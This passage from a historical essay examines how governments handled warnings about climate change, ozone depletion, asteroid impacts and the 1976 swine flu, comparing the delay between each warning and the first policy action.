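The case for research and adaptation followed from these dates. If the changes came slowly, farmers who relied on rain could adjust, and engineers could work out which coasts to defend. Schelling also argued that the world of 2050 or 2080 would be so different that nobody in 1983 could say what its worst problems would be. Research in the meantime might produce better alternatives to coal. The report therefore recommended a larger research programme, including work on alternative fuels, and no near-term change in energy policy. It added that gases other than carbon dioxide might be an easier place to start.

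William Nierenberg asked for "concern, but not panic". The members warned in their summary, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined." But at a meeting in March 1982, they had agreed that it was premature to talk about cutting emissions.

Both reports accepted that the warming was coming, and neither proposed limiting fossil fuels soon. Seidel and Keyes, of the EPA, thought the available policies would do too little, which is a form of resignation. The Academy's committee instead thought it was too early to choose a policy.

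Reagan administration officials used the Academy's reassurances against the EPA study, which they called "alarmist", according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026). A New York Times editorial summed up the Academy's message as "the greenhouse effect is for real but we can live with it". In the same month, one part of the government despaired of preventing the warming and another played it down, which is closer to the simultaneous denials that Cohen documented than to a sequence of stages.

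People involved still disagree about how far apart the two reports were on the science. Joseph Smagorinsky, who wrote the Academy's chapter on climate models, said the EPA had been "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". Seidel told Gizmodo that the underlying science was probably 98 per cent identical. That is reasonable for carbon dioxide, which the EPA expected to double by 2060 and the Academy around 2070, but not for sea level, which the EPA projected would rise by 48 to 380 centimetres by 2100.

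### Did the chairman soften the report?

Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008) that scientists were moving towards a consensus for action by 1980, and that William Nierenberg rewrote the message for political reasons. They said he played down the worries of the committee's physical scientists in the summary and gave prominence to the economists.

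Nierenberg and colleagues went through the committee's minutes and letters and reached the opposite view. They point out that Congress, not the chairman, had asked for a study of economic and social effects. William Nierenberg was already leading the work a year before Reagan's election. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, wrote most of the synthesis. A panel on detecting climate change supplied the claim that warming might fall in the lower part of Charney's range, a claim Oreskes and her co-authors thought the chairman had inserted without evidence. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, wrote in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward if any member had objected.

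Nicolas Nierenberg, the lead author on this defence, is the chairman's son, and some of the evidence is weak. Perry was recalling events from 24 years earlier. The draft sent to outside reviewers and the committee's reply to them are both missing from the archive, so nobody can tell which criticisms changed the text. The minutes are still the best available evidence on the charge that the chairman overrode his colleagues, and they count against it.

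The report may still have been too relaxed, even though the committee's members agreed on it. One outside reviewer, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that the draft gave an impression of "let's cool it". He was a lifelong advocate of nuclear power and wanted the committee to recommend it. Another reviewer objected that the committee had missed a chance to calm people down. Nierenberg and colleagues say that the other reviewers were content with the balance. If they are right, it is harder to blame the passive advice of 1983 on a partisan chairman, because it was the considered view of leading scientists and economists.

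### How sound was the resignation?

The EPA study used "infeasible" to mean politically unacceptable and too expensive, not physically impossible. Seidel and Keyes reasonably predicted that governments would not give up coal, but readers who concluded that not much could be done took this to mean that governments were unable to.

Judging the policies by when the world would pass 2°C also made them look weak. That date depends a good deal on gases already in the air and power stations already built, so no policy can delay it very much. A policy has much more time to affect the temperature in 2100. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, the EPA projected that the ban on coal and shale oil would lower the warming in 2100 from 5°C to 3.5°C. Removing almost a third of the warming sounds much more useful than delaying 2°C by 25 years, though both figures describe the same ban. The much cheaper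 ban on shale oil and synthetic fuels would delay 2°C by only five years but might cut emissions significantly by 2100. Einhorn and Charo recommended it for that reason, along with energy-saving measures that would pay for themselves anyway.

*Can we delay a greenhouse warming*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory with the same title as the EPA study, disputed at the time that the answer was "not much". It pointed out that methane and nitrous oxide contributed to the warming in the EPA's scenarios, and that their role was poorly understood. The taxes and bans were aimed at fossil fuels, so if other gases cause part of the warming, a ban on coal will seem feeble even when it works well on carbon dioxide. The EPA itself calculated that uncertainty about these gases could make the 2°C date fifteen years earlier or thirty years later, a wider range than the effect of any policy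 in its table.

Unlike some of the study's other weaknesses, its treatment of coal bans made policy look better. Seidel and Keyes left out the carbon dioxide from wood and crops burned in place of coal because they assumed new forests would absorb it. Without that assumption, the delays of 15 and 25 years would have been shorter.

In 1987 Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group in Washington, published results from a model that included all the main greenhouse gases. He calculated when the gases in the air would commit the world to a warming of roughly 1.5 to 4.5°C. That date varied by about six decades depending on policy, according to *Curbing Energy Use Seen Delaying Greenhouse Effect*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. It would be 2025 on existing trends, but an all-out effort would delay it until after 2075, the last year the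 model covered. Waiting thirty years to begin would add 0.25 to 0.8°C to the eventual warming.

The agency report wrongly said that the EPA had considered only carbon dioxide. The EPA had included other gases in its scenarios but had not tested policies against them. Mintzer's sixty years also can't be compared directly with the EPA's twenty-five, because he was counting to a different event. The all-out effort in his model required each person to use 31 to 37 per cent less energy, which in 1987 was hardly easier to imagine than a ban on coal. The Institute also wanted action, which may have influenced the assumptions behind his results. Mintzer's work undercut the claim that governments' choices made little difference, and it estimated the effects of delay, but it did not show that governments would make the effort.

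In 1980 Schelling favored learning more before acting. The main difficulty with this approach is that carbon dioxide accumulates in the meantime. Scientists did learn quickly, but their knowledge reduces the harm only if somebody acts on it.

In 1981 Lester Lave, an economist at Carnegie-Mellon University, made the plainest case for giving up on prevention. He argued that scientists might need until 2000 to confirm the warming, governments might need decades more to reach an agreement, and changing fuels would take decades after that. By then it would be late in the twenty-first century, so Lave thought that trying to prevent the warming was a waste of effort and that people should rely on their ability to adapt. His guesses about the first two delays were plausible. But long delays are a reason to start early, and governments can shorten the second and third. Like the EPA's readers, Lave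 treated prevention as all or nothing.

If officials had truly preferred to adapt, they should have been preparing to do so. In *The Greenhouse Effect*, the proceedings of a 1984 symposium, Abrahamson and Ciborowski (1988) noted that many adaptive measures take a long time to prepare and would also have to begin fairly soon. They found neither a policy to limit emissions nor an integrated programme for adaptation.

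Seidel said in his interview that alternatives to fossil fuels had become far cheaper than he and Keyes expected in the EPA study, and that he could not find the word "wind" anywhere in the report. The Academy's suggestion about other gases was easier to follow. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict chlorofluorocarbons, which also trap heat. The judgment that governments would not ban coal remained correct for decades.

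### From the hearing room to a treaty

The disagreement between the two reports made news for a while, but by 1984 coverage of global warming was falling. That fits the cycle Downs described, except that the alarm faded before anyone had seriously debated the cost of a solution. Interest returned in the hot summer of 1988. On 23 June James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. According to the American Institute of Physics, a few outspoken scientists made the public fully aware of the problem that summer, and fierce political disputes over the cost of regulation followed.

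By then the EPA had moved on from its earlier verdict. Congress had asked it to study both the effects of warming and ways to stabilise the climate. *EPA's Draft Reports to Congress on Global Warming*, a 1990 overview, criticised the agency's work on effects as possibly too cautious. The agency had considered a sea-level rise of one to two metres, but the overview argued that the seas could rise much further over several centuries.

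In June 1992 the United States and more than 150 other countries signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. Its stated objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. The richer countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000, but the American government had refused to accept that as a binding target.

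The first credible warning dates from 1965. Official acknowledgment is best dated to October 1983, when, as the New York Times noted, a federal agency declared for the first time that global warming was a threat and not a theoretical problem. The 1965 report is a possible alternative, but it came from advisers who did not speak for the government. If the convention counts as the first binding measure, the delay from the first warning was 27 years. Counting it is generous, because it required members to report their emissions and adopt policies but set no enforceable limit. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set limits for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it.

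### Classifying the arguments for delay

By 2020 fewer opponents of climate policy denied the warming outright, and researchers had begun to study the arguments of people who accepted it but resisted action. In *Discourses of Climate Delay* (2020), William Lamb and colleagues sorted these arguments into four groups. Some, such as the claim that another country should go first, redirect responsibility. Others promote solutions that change little, such as technologies that do not yet exist. A third group stresses the downsides of action. The last group, which they call surrender, consists of claims that change is impossible or that catastrophe is already certain.

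Lave's three lags and the popular reading of the EPA study would both belong under surrender. The remark that American action alone has limited effect resembles the first group when someone uses it to excuse doing nothing. The Academy's report is harder to place. The Academy hoped research would yield better options, which looks like the second group, but postponing a decision for lack of knowledge was more respectable in 1983 than in 2020.

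Lamb and colleagues built their categories from examples and did not count how often each argument occurs, so their classification cannot show whether surrender is common among officials. They acknowledge that such arguments often start from legitimate concerns and become arguments for delay because of how people use them. Mintzer warned in a 1987 study that it seemed too late to avoid substantial warming altogether. On its own, that warning would read as surrender, but Mintzer used it to argue for cutting energy use without further delay.

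## The ozone layer and asteroid impacts: two risks on which governments acted before disaster

In the 1980s, while American officials were delaying limits on carbon dioxide, some of the same agencies were negotiating limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Governments agreed to cut CFCs before anyone had measured harm to people. In the 1990s the American government began a search for dangerous asteroids, although no asteroid had ever destroyed a city. Some officials dismissed each danger, but they did not delay action until it was too late for prevention, which makes these two cases the clearest exceptions to the claimed sequence.

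### Chlorine in the stratosphere

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. It makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, and most of it lies more than six miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause skin cancer. CFCs are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and they seemed to have no effect on ozone because they react with almost nothing.

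In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made CFCs a danger to the ozone layer. Most gases break down or wash out in the rain, but CFCs drift slowly up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. It then passes that atom to a loose oxygen atom, which makes more ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. CFCs last for about a century, so the loss would continue long after factories stopped making them.

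This warning was credible, since other chemists could check each step, but it was only a theory. It met a "firestorm of criticism" from scientists and businesses, as Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator on ozone, recalled in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005).

American consumers acted before their government did. According to Benedick, press coverage between 1976 and 1978 persuaded millions of people to stop buying CFC sprays, and the market collapsed. In 1977 Congress added a section on ozone to the Clean Air Act that required the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove that damage had occurred. The EPA banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada and Sweden adopted similar bans.

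The warning came in 1974, officials acknowledged it by 1977 at the latest, and the first binding measure followed in 1978. The government acted within four years, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, which refutes the strict claim that officials always waste the chance to act. The measure was easy, however, because spray cans had ready substitutes and had already lost many of their customers, and the ban did not cover refrigeration, foam or industrial solvents.

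### A pause, a lawsuit and a treaty without limits

Progress towards regulating CFCs then slowed. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, which made the danger seem smaller. The EPA's first leaders under President Reagan dropped plans for wider controls, while companies found new uses for CFCs in electronics and insulation.

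The industry had also organised. According to *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, the American CFC business was worth about $8 billion in the mid-1970s and directly employed more than 600,000 people. The paper also says that a few sceptics with corporate backing delayed controls for many years. That may give the sceptics too much credit, because an honest regulator would also have slowed down as the Academy's estimates fell.

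The 1977 law kept officials from dropping the subject. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA under it, and the settlement required the agency to decide by a fixed date in 1987 whether the country needed further controls. The agency could still decide against them.

Diplomatic negotiations had been moving more slowly. The United Nations Environment Programme decided in 1981 to draft a global convention. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, or IISD (2021), traces that decision to an earlier plan for research and monitoring. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its members promised to cooperate on research but accepted no limits on CFCs, because the delegates could not agree on any. The delegates agreed to hold scientific and economic workshops and then resume negotiations, aiming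 for a protocol on controls in 1987.

### How much the ozone hole mattered

Two months after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Benedick repeats the story that American satellites had missed the loss because their computers automatically rejected such low readings. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, warns that this familiar explanation, which he admits he has also given, may well be wrong.

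The officials involved saw less of a connection between the discovery of the ozone hole and the treaty than popular accounts usually do. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, for instance, presents the discovery as what spurred governments to adopt the limits they had failed to adopt in Vienna. But Benedick testified that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the theory and might have had natural causes.

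His recollection matches the briefing papers for a White House meeting on 20 May 1987, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). The papers described the cause of the hole as "not established" and its global implications, if any, as unknown. Evidence from the rest of the world was also inconclusive. Ground stations with records back to 1960 showed no trend. Satellites and a smaller group of stations showed a decline, mostly since 1981, but a drifting sensor, a volcanic eruption or changes in the Sun might have explained it.

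The American negotiators therefore relied on the theory, the models and the long life of CFCs. Benedick told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, because opponents could use any exaggeration against them. The ozone hole probably kept the press and the public interested, but the negotiators did not base their case on it. Benedick has an interest in presenting the treaty as foresight rather than a reaction to bad news, but the 1987 papers, which came from officials who disagreed sharply with one another, support him on this point.

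### Hats and sunglasses

In September 1986 the industry's main lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, dropped its total opposition and accepted the idea of a global limit. Two months later the State Department approved an American negotiating position that called mainly for an early freeze on CFC emissions, followed by scheduled cuts that might reach 95 per cent. Unexpected resistance came from inside the administration.

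Its leader was Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, who had allies in the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the budget office and the White House science office. They reopened the scientific questions and argued that controls would hurt the economy. At a meeting of the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee handling the issue, Hodel suggested a campaign to encourage people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream. The proposal soon leaked, and the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported that conservationists had named it the "Ray-Ban Plan". Hodel's spokesman did not deny the proposal but called it one of several options that the President should see. An aide said that regulation conflicted with Reagan's philosophy of limited government.

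Hodel proposed letting the ozone layer thin and leaving people to protect themselves, much as some climate advisers had recommended adaptation in 1983. He was not claiming that governments could do nothing about the thinning. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council objected that crops, fish and wildlife could not protect themselves with hats.

In a memorandum of 15 May, Thomas Moore of Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers used the EPA's risk estimates to calculate the effect of a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut. He estimated that this would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. It would cost at most $13 billion, and the benefits would be roughly a hundred times as large. A further cut of 30 per cent would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worthwhile, though by a smaller margin.

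The calculation assumed that people would not change their behaviour, which seemed to let Hodel argue that the treaty would save fewer lives if everyone covered up. The council answered in its talking points that it was "worth a lot to people to be able to go outside freely", so a government that counted the benefit of hats also had to count what people lost by needing them. The estimate of deaths was uncertain because it depended on projections far into the future. But with a ratio of benefits to costs of a hundred to one, the estimate could have been ten times too high and the benefits of the first cuts would still have far exceeded their costs.

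These economists were not natural allies of the EPA. In *Domestic Policy Council with the President*, the Council of Economic Advisers' notes for a June 1987 meeting, they recalled being sceptical at first because environmentalists had too often been like "the boy who cried wolf". Their support therefore carried weight with officials who distrusted environmental groups.

In a letter of 1 June to Edwin Meese, the Attorney General and chair of the Domestic Policy Council, Secretary of State George Shultz wrote that scientific certainty was probably unattainable and that a reversal would embarrass the country abroad. The letter is among the State Department papers in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987). Shultz added that without a treaty, a court or Congress might impose controls on American companies alone, which he called the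 worst outcome for them. That week the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a treaty that would cut CFCs by at least half.

Reagan met the Domestic Policy Council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. Six days later he initialled the options that State and the EPA wanted, including a second cut of 30 per cent that would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it. The hardest question was whether to make this cut automatic. According to the council, only State and the EPA supported doing so. Six other agencies wanted the cut to depend on a new vote, and three wanted no second cut on the schedule.

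Historians have not fully explained his choice. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024), based on declassified papers, credits Shultz and the economists. It also notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the conservatives in the administration and that Reagan had recently had skin cancers removed. Benedick thinks the ridicule of the hats led to the decision. The ridicule embarrassed Hodel, but a White House official had immediately told reporters that the idea was "not a serious option", and the serious dispute was over the second cut.

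### From a half cut to a phase-out

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, which froze CFC production and scheduled a cut of about half. While governments were negotiating the last details, scientists were flying research aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole. David Fahey, who took part, told E&E News that the flights produced the pivotal evidence implicating chlorine (*How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*). The first results came out about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were responsible for the hole and that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and Asia.

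The 1987 treaty turned out to be too weak. The models behind it had failed to predict the ozone hole because ozone over Antarctica had not responded to rising chlorine until the concentration passed about two parts per billion, and then it collapsed. Scientists now calculated that holding chlorine at its existing level would make the hole permanent. In September 1988, before the treaty had entered into force, the head of the EPA called for a complete phase-out.

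The negotiators had allowed for this kind of surprise. The protocol required regular scientific reviews, after which its members could tighten the limits without starting again. They did so repeatedly, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. The protocol is a good example of the easily corrected decisions that Collingridge had recommended.

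The delay was four years in the few countries that banned aerosols early and about thirteen years elsewhere. In Britain, where ministers strongly opposed controls, the government stopped funding the Antarctic scientists who had found the ozone hole, a decision Benedick attributes to politics. The American chemical industry paid for the work instead because it wanted the uncertainty resolved.

### Asteroids and the giggle factor

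The history of asteroid risk shows how governments respond when no industry has a reason to oppose prevention. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists published a study of a thin layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. The clay contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, and they estimated from the amount in the clay that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck the planet. They argued that dust from the impact had blocked sunlight and stopped plants from growing.

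The paper was about the distant past, but it was also a warning, because large asteroids still cross the Earth's orbit. NASA held a workshop on the danger in 1981, but no search programme followed. Astronomers complained of a "giggle factor" when they raised the subject with officials. Their proposals had failed, so the complaint is better evidence of how they felt than of why they got no money. Officials also had reasonable grounds to wait, since an impact large enough to threaten civilisation occurs only once in several hundred thousand years.

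In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed within twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. The next year, a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that an impact was very unlikely but serious enough to study. NASA's resulting report, the *Spaceguard Survey* of 1992, proposed a search to find nearly all the asteroids more than a kilometre wide within 25 years. The search required six new telescopes, at about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, which Congress did not fund.

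Attitudes changed in July 1994, when fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some of them larger than the Earth. The impacts were a focusing event that hurt nobody, and Astronomy (2025) describes them as a "wake-up call" for Congress and NASA. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. Astronomers knew of about 20 per cent at the time.

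The warning came in 1980, the House committee acknowledged the risk in 1990, and the first funded programme began in 1998, eighteen years after the warning, which is a long delay. A search does not by itself stop an asteroid, but it has to come first because deflection needs years of notice. The search also lowered the estimated risk, because most of the asteroids astronomers found were on safe orbits.

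### A goal met and a deadline missed

NASA reached the goal for large asteroids a little late. In *WISE Finds Fewer Asteroids near Earth* (2011), Amy Mainzer of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced that astronomers had found 93 per cent of them. The share is now about 95 per cent. NASA counts 874 known asteroids of this size and estimates that about 50 have yet to be found.

Smaller asteroids have been harder to find. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those over 140 metres wide by 2020, because asteroids of that size could devastate a region. NASA missed the deadline and is still far from the target. It has found 11,373 and estimates that 14,000 remain, so it has found about 45 per cent of the total. Kelly Fast, its planetary defence officer, gave a rougher figure of 40 per cent in February 2026.

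Asteroids are hard to find and measure partly for physical reasons. Ordinary telescopes detect reflected sunlight, so a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. These telescopes also cannot look towards the Sun. The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured well over a thousand people came from that direction, and nobody detected it beforehand. An infrared telescope in space can detect an asteroid's own heat, which gives a better measure of its size, and can search much closer to the Sun.

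NASA is building such a telescope, the Near-Earth Object Surveyor. Funding constraints delayed its projected launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives an earlier launch date of September 2027. In October 2026 NASA (2026) was still preparing the spacecraft's sunshade. After launch, the telescope would need ten to twelve years to complete the survey, so it could not finish before the late 2030s. The survey was due in 2020.

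### Changing an orbit

Deflection was only a theory until NASA tested it successfully in September 2022. The agency crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a 160-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, at about 14,000 miles an hour. Astronomers chose a pair of asteroids because they could measure a small change in the orbit by timing how often one passed in front of the other. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit its companion. According to OKDIARIO's *Hito científico mundial*, a Spanish news report, the impact shortened that by 33 minutes, and NASA's minimum for success was 73 seconds. Later measurements showed that the crash had also very slightly altered the pair's path around the Sun.

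The test does not mean that the Earth has a defence ready. An asteroid ten times as wide has about a thousand times the mass, so the same blow would change its speed by only a thousandth as much. Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission at Johns Hopkins University, warned that no similar spacecraft was ready and that she saw no one making the necessary investment. The Washington Times (2026) also reported that there was no means of deflecting an asteroid.

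An asteroid tested the warning system in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered 2024 YR4, roughly 40 to 90 metres wide, in late December 2024, and astronomers calculated a small chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032. When that chance passed 1 per cent in January, an international network of observatories issued a public notice under rules that governments and space agencies had agreed years earlier. A separate group of space agencies began to discuss possible missions, and astronomers obtained time on the largest telescopes.

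The estimate climbed to about 3 per cent in mid-February and fell to almost nothing within a week. Such a rise and fall is normal. Astronomers at first know only a wide band of places where an asteroid might be on a given day. As new observations narrow the band, the Earth takes up more of what remains, so the calculated risk rises until the band no longer includes the Earth. The warning was not wrong, because astronomers never claimed more than a small chance. Officials also did not have to decide from scratch whether to believe it, as they would with a novel risk, because they already had a threshold and a procedure.

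### Why governments acted

One explanation for the ozone treaty is that the problem was unusually simple. The United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90 per cent of the world's production and use of CFCs, so a few governments could settle most of it, which helped a great deal. A related explanation is that substitutes were available, which was true for spray cans in 1978 but only partly true for other uses in 1987. Shultz believed companies could manage a 20 per cent cut with existing products. But according to the White House papers, new chemicals were five to ten years away, probably closer to ten, and the manufacturer DuPont expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. After the treaty had assured them of a market, companies found alternatives sooner and more cheaply than they had predicted.

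Economists and lawyers tend to explain the action by its low cost. Sunstein (2019), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. American cuts alone would not have saved the ozone layer, but they would have prevented more harm than they cost. If so, the race argument had little force in Washington. Orszag and Dinan (2011), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, describe how Britain resisted limits on CFCs but later supported limits on greenhouse gases, the reverse of the American record. That pattern fits an explanation based on national costs better than one based on general environmental concern. But the State Department had approved its strong position six months before the Council of Economic Advisers produced its figures, so the figures did not create the policy, though they did protect it from Hodel and his allies.

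Cost may also explain NASA's progress in finding asteroids. NASA nearly finished the cheap search for the largest ones on time, but finding the smaller ones required a telescope costing more than a billion dollars, and that project is late.

The absence of organised opponents explains much less. Governments agreed the ozone treaty even though CFC makers had a lobby of about 500 companies. Some European governments sided with the manufacturers so openly that Benedick's team found an official European instruction on a French manufacturer's letterhead. The asteroid survey has no organised opponents, yet it is still years behind schedule. A programme without opponents also tends to lack determined supporters, and can lose funding every year even though nobody has argued against it.

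Visible events mattered more for asteroids than for ozone. The aerosol ban came seven years before the discovery of the hole, whereas the Spaceguard proposal made no progress until a comet hit Jupiter. Even then, NASA took four more years to adopt its goal, which it did after a brief scare in March 1998 about an asteroid that astronomers thought might hit the Earth in 2028.

Persistent individuals worked on both problems, and Benedick, Shultz and Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, probably saved the second CFC cut. But much of the evidence comes from the participants, and persistent people also work on problems that governments neglect. Advocates of ozone controls, unlike asteroid researchers, had a law that an outside group could enforce in court. Without a treaty in 1987, that law might have led to controls on American companies alone, so even officials who disliked regulation had a reason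 to want one. Congress also gave NASA a deadline of 2020, but when it passed with more than half of the asteroids still undiscovered, nothing forced the government to pay for a faster search.

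## Swine flu in 1976 and mad cow disease in Britain: errors in opposite directions

Governments limited CFCs and began looking for asteroids before either had caused a disaster. But governments that act early may prepare for a danger that never arrives. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole country against an influenza pandemic that did not come. In 1986 British vets found a new disease in cattle. Ministers told the public for most of the next decade that beef was safe, then had to announce that eating it had probably infected some people.

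### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill, and one died after an overnight march. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary flu. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta found that the dead man and three others had swine flu, which nobody had seen spread among people since the 1920s.

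The fullest account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study by two Harvard professors that Joseph Califano, the new Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, ordered in 1977. It explains that specialists believed a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies to it. Specialists also thought, on scanty evidence, that pandemics occurred about once a decade. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that the interval was exactly eleven years, a rule he drew from three outbreaks.

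Other evidence was more reassuring. Thirteen men had been ill and one had died. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, though *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the then director of the government's infectious disease institute, gives a figure of about 200. By either estimate, most of those infected had barely noticed. By March, searches in New Jersey, at other Army camps and abroad had found no further spread.

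The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March and agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, though nobody gave a number at the meeting. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and had to order them soon, so the advisers also agreed that production should begin. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, but nobody answered him.

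### How a small chance became a yes-or-no decision

Within three days David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a nine-page memorandum for the White House. He called a pandemic a "strong possibility", mentioned 1918, and described the situation as "go or no go". He listed four options but wrote three of them to be rejected. Under the fourth, the government would buy vaccine for all 213 million Americans and vaccinate them within three months.

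The memorandum combined two decisions with different deadlines. The government had about two weeks to decide on production because of the egg supply, but it could have waited months to decide whether to vaccinate. Sencer's staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine and rejected the idea because a shot takes two weeks to give protection, flu develops in a few days, and air travellers could spread it across the country before clinics caught up. This was a serious argument, but the President never heard the case against it.

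Officials also exaggerated the danger as they reported it to one another. On 15 March David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, asked how likely a pandemic was, and an official replied, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean the chance was above zero. He thought that was enough reason to act, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to bother. Later that morning he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Five days earlier the advisers had in mind a 2 to 20 per cent chance of a pandemic of any kind, and few of them expected a severe one. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2 per cent chance of spread, combined with a 2 per cent chance of 1918's severity, gives a 1 in 2,500 chance of a pandemic that severe.

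Officials also worried about blame. A senior health official warned Sencer how it would sound if people died after the government had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". An aide to President Ford called the memorandum "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford turned it down.

Ford did look for dissent. On 24 March he met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rivals who had each developed a polio vaccine. He asked for a show of hands, and all went up. When he asked for objections there was a long silence, and he offered to hear doubts privately in the Oval Office. But nobody had invited Alexander, and many of the guests assumed that Ford had already decided. One of them later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and the same evening CBS News reported that some public health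 officials privately thought it premature.

Congress approved the $135 million, and Ford signed it into law on 15 April. He had acknowledged the risk on 24 March, but the first warning had come on 12 February, so the delay from warning to law was nine weeks.

### Two and a half months of vaccination

Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, and the bill to protect them from lawsuits stalled in Congress. In August an unexplained pneumonia, later named Legionnaires' disease, killed people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. The outbreak frightened Congress into passing the bill within a week, although the disease was not swine flu.

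Vaccination began on 1 October. Days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their shots, and several states suspended their clinics. The deaths were almost certainly a coincidence, since some elderly people die every day with or without a vaccination, but the CDC had not prepared the states for such deaths.

Then doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, usually temporary. The CDC was watching for side effects more closely than in any earlier programme. Its investigators counted 532 cases among people who had recently been vaccinated, and estimated that the vaccine had caused almost one extra case for every 100,000 adults who received it. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, which implies about 400 extra cases. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg put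 the risk of death at about one in two million, which implies about twenty deaths.

A risk that small would have been worth taking during a pandemic, but by December there was still no sign of one. On the 16th the government suspended the programme to study the figures, and mass vaccination never resumed.

### Wrong, or only unlucky?

Ford's decision to vaccinate the whole country may have been reasonable even though the pandemic never came. Almost every adviser had thought a pandemic unlikely, but even a 5 per cent risk can justify expensive precautions. The pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 Americans, so a 2 per cent chance of another like it amounted to 1,400 expected deaths. Vaccinating everyone would have caused perhaps a hundred deaths from the side effect, which nobody yet knew about. On these rough figures, mass vaccination was a better bet than doing nothing, even at the lowest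 odds the advisers had in mind.

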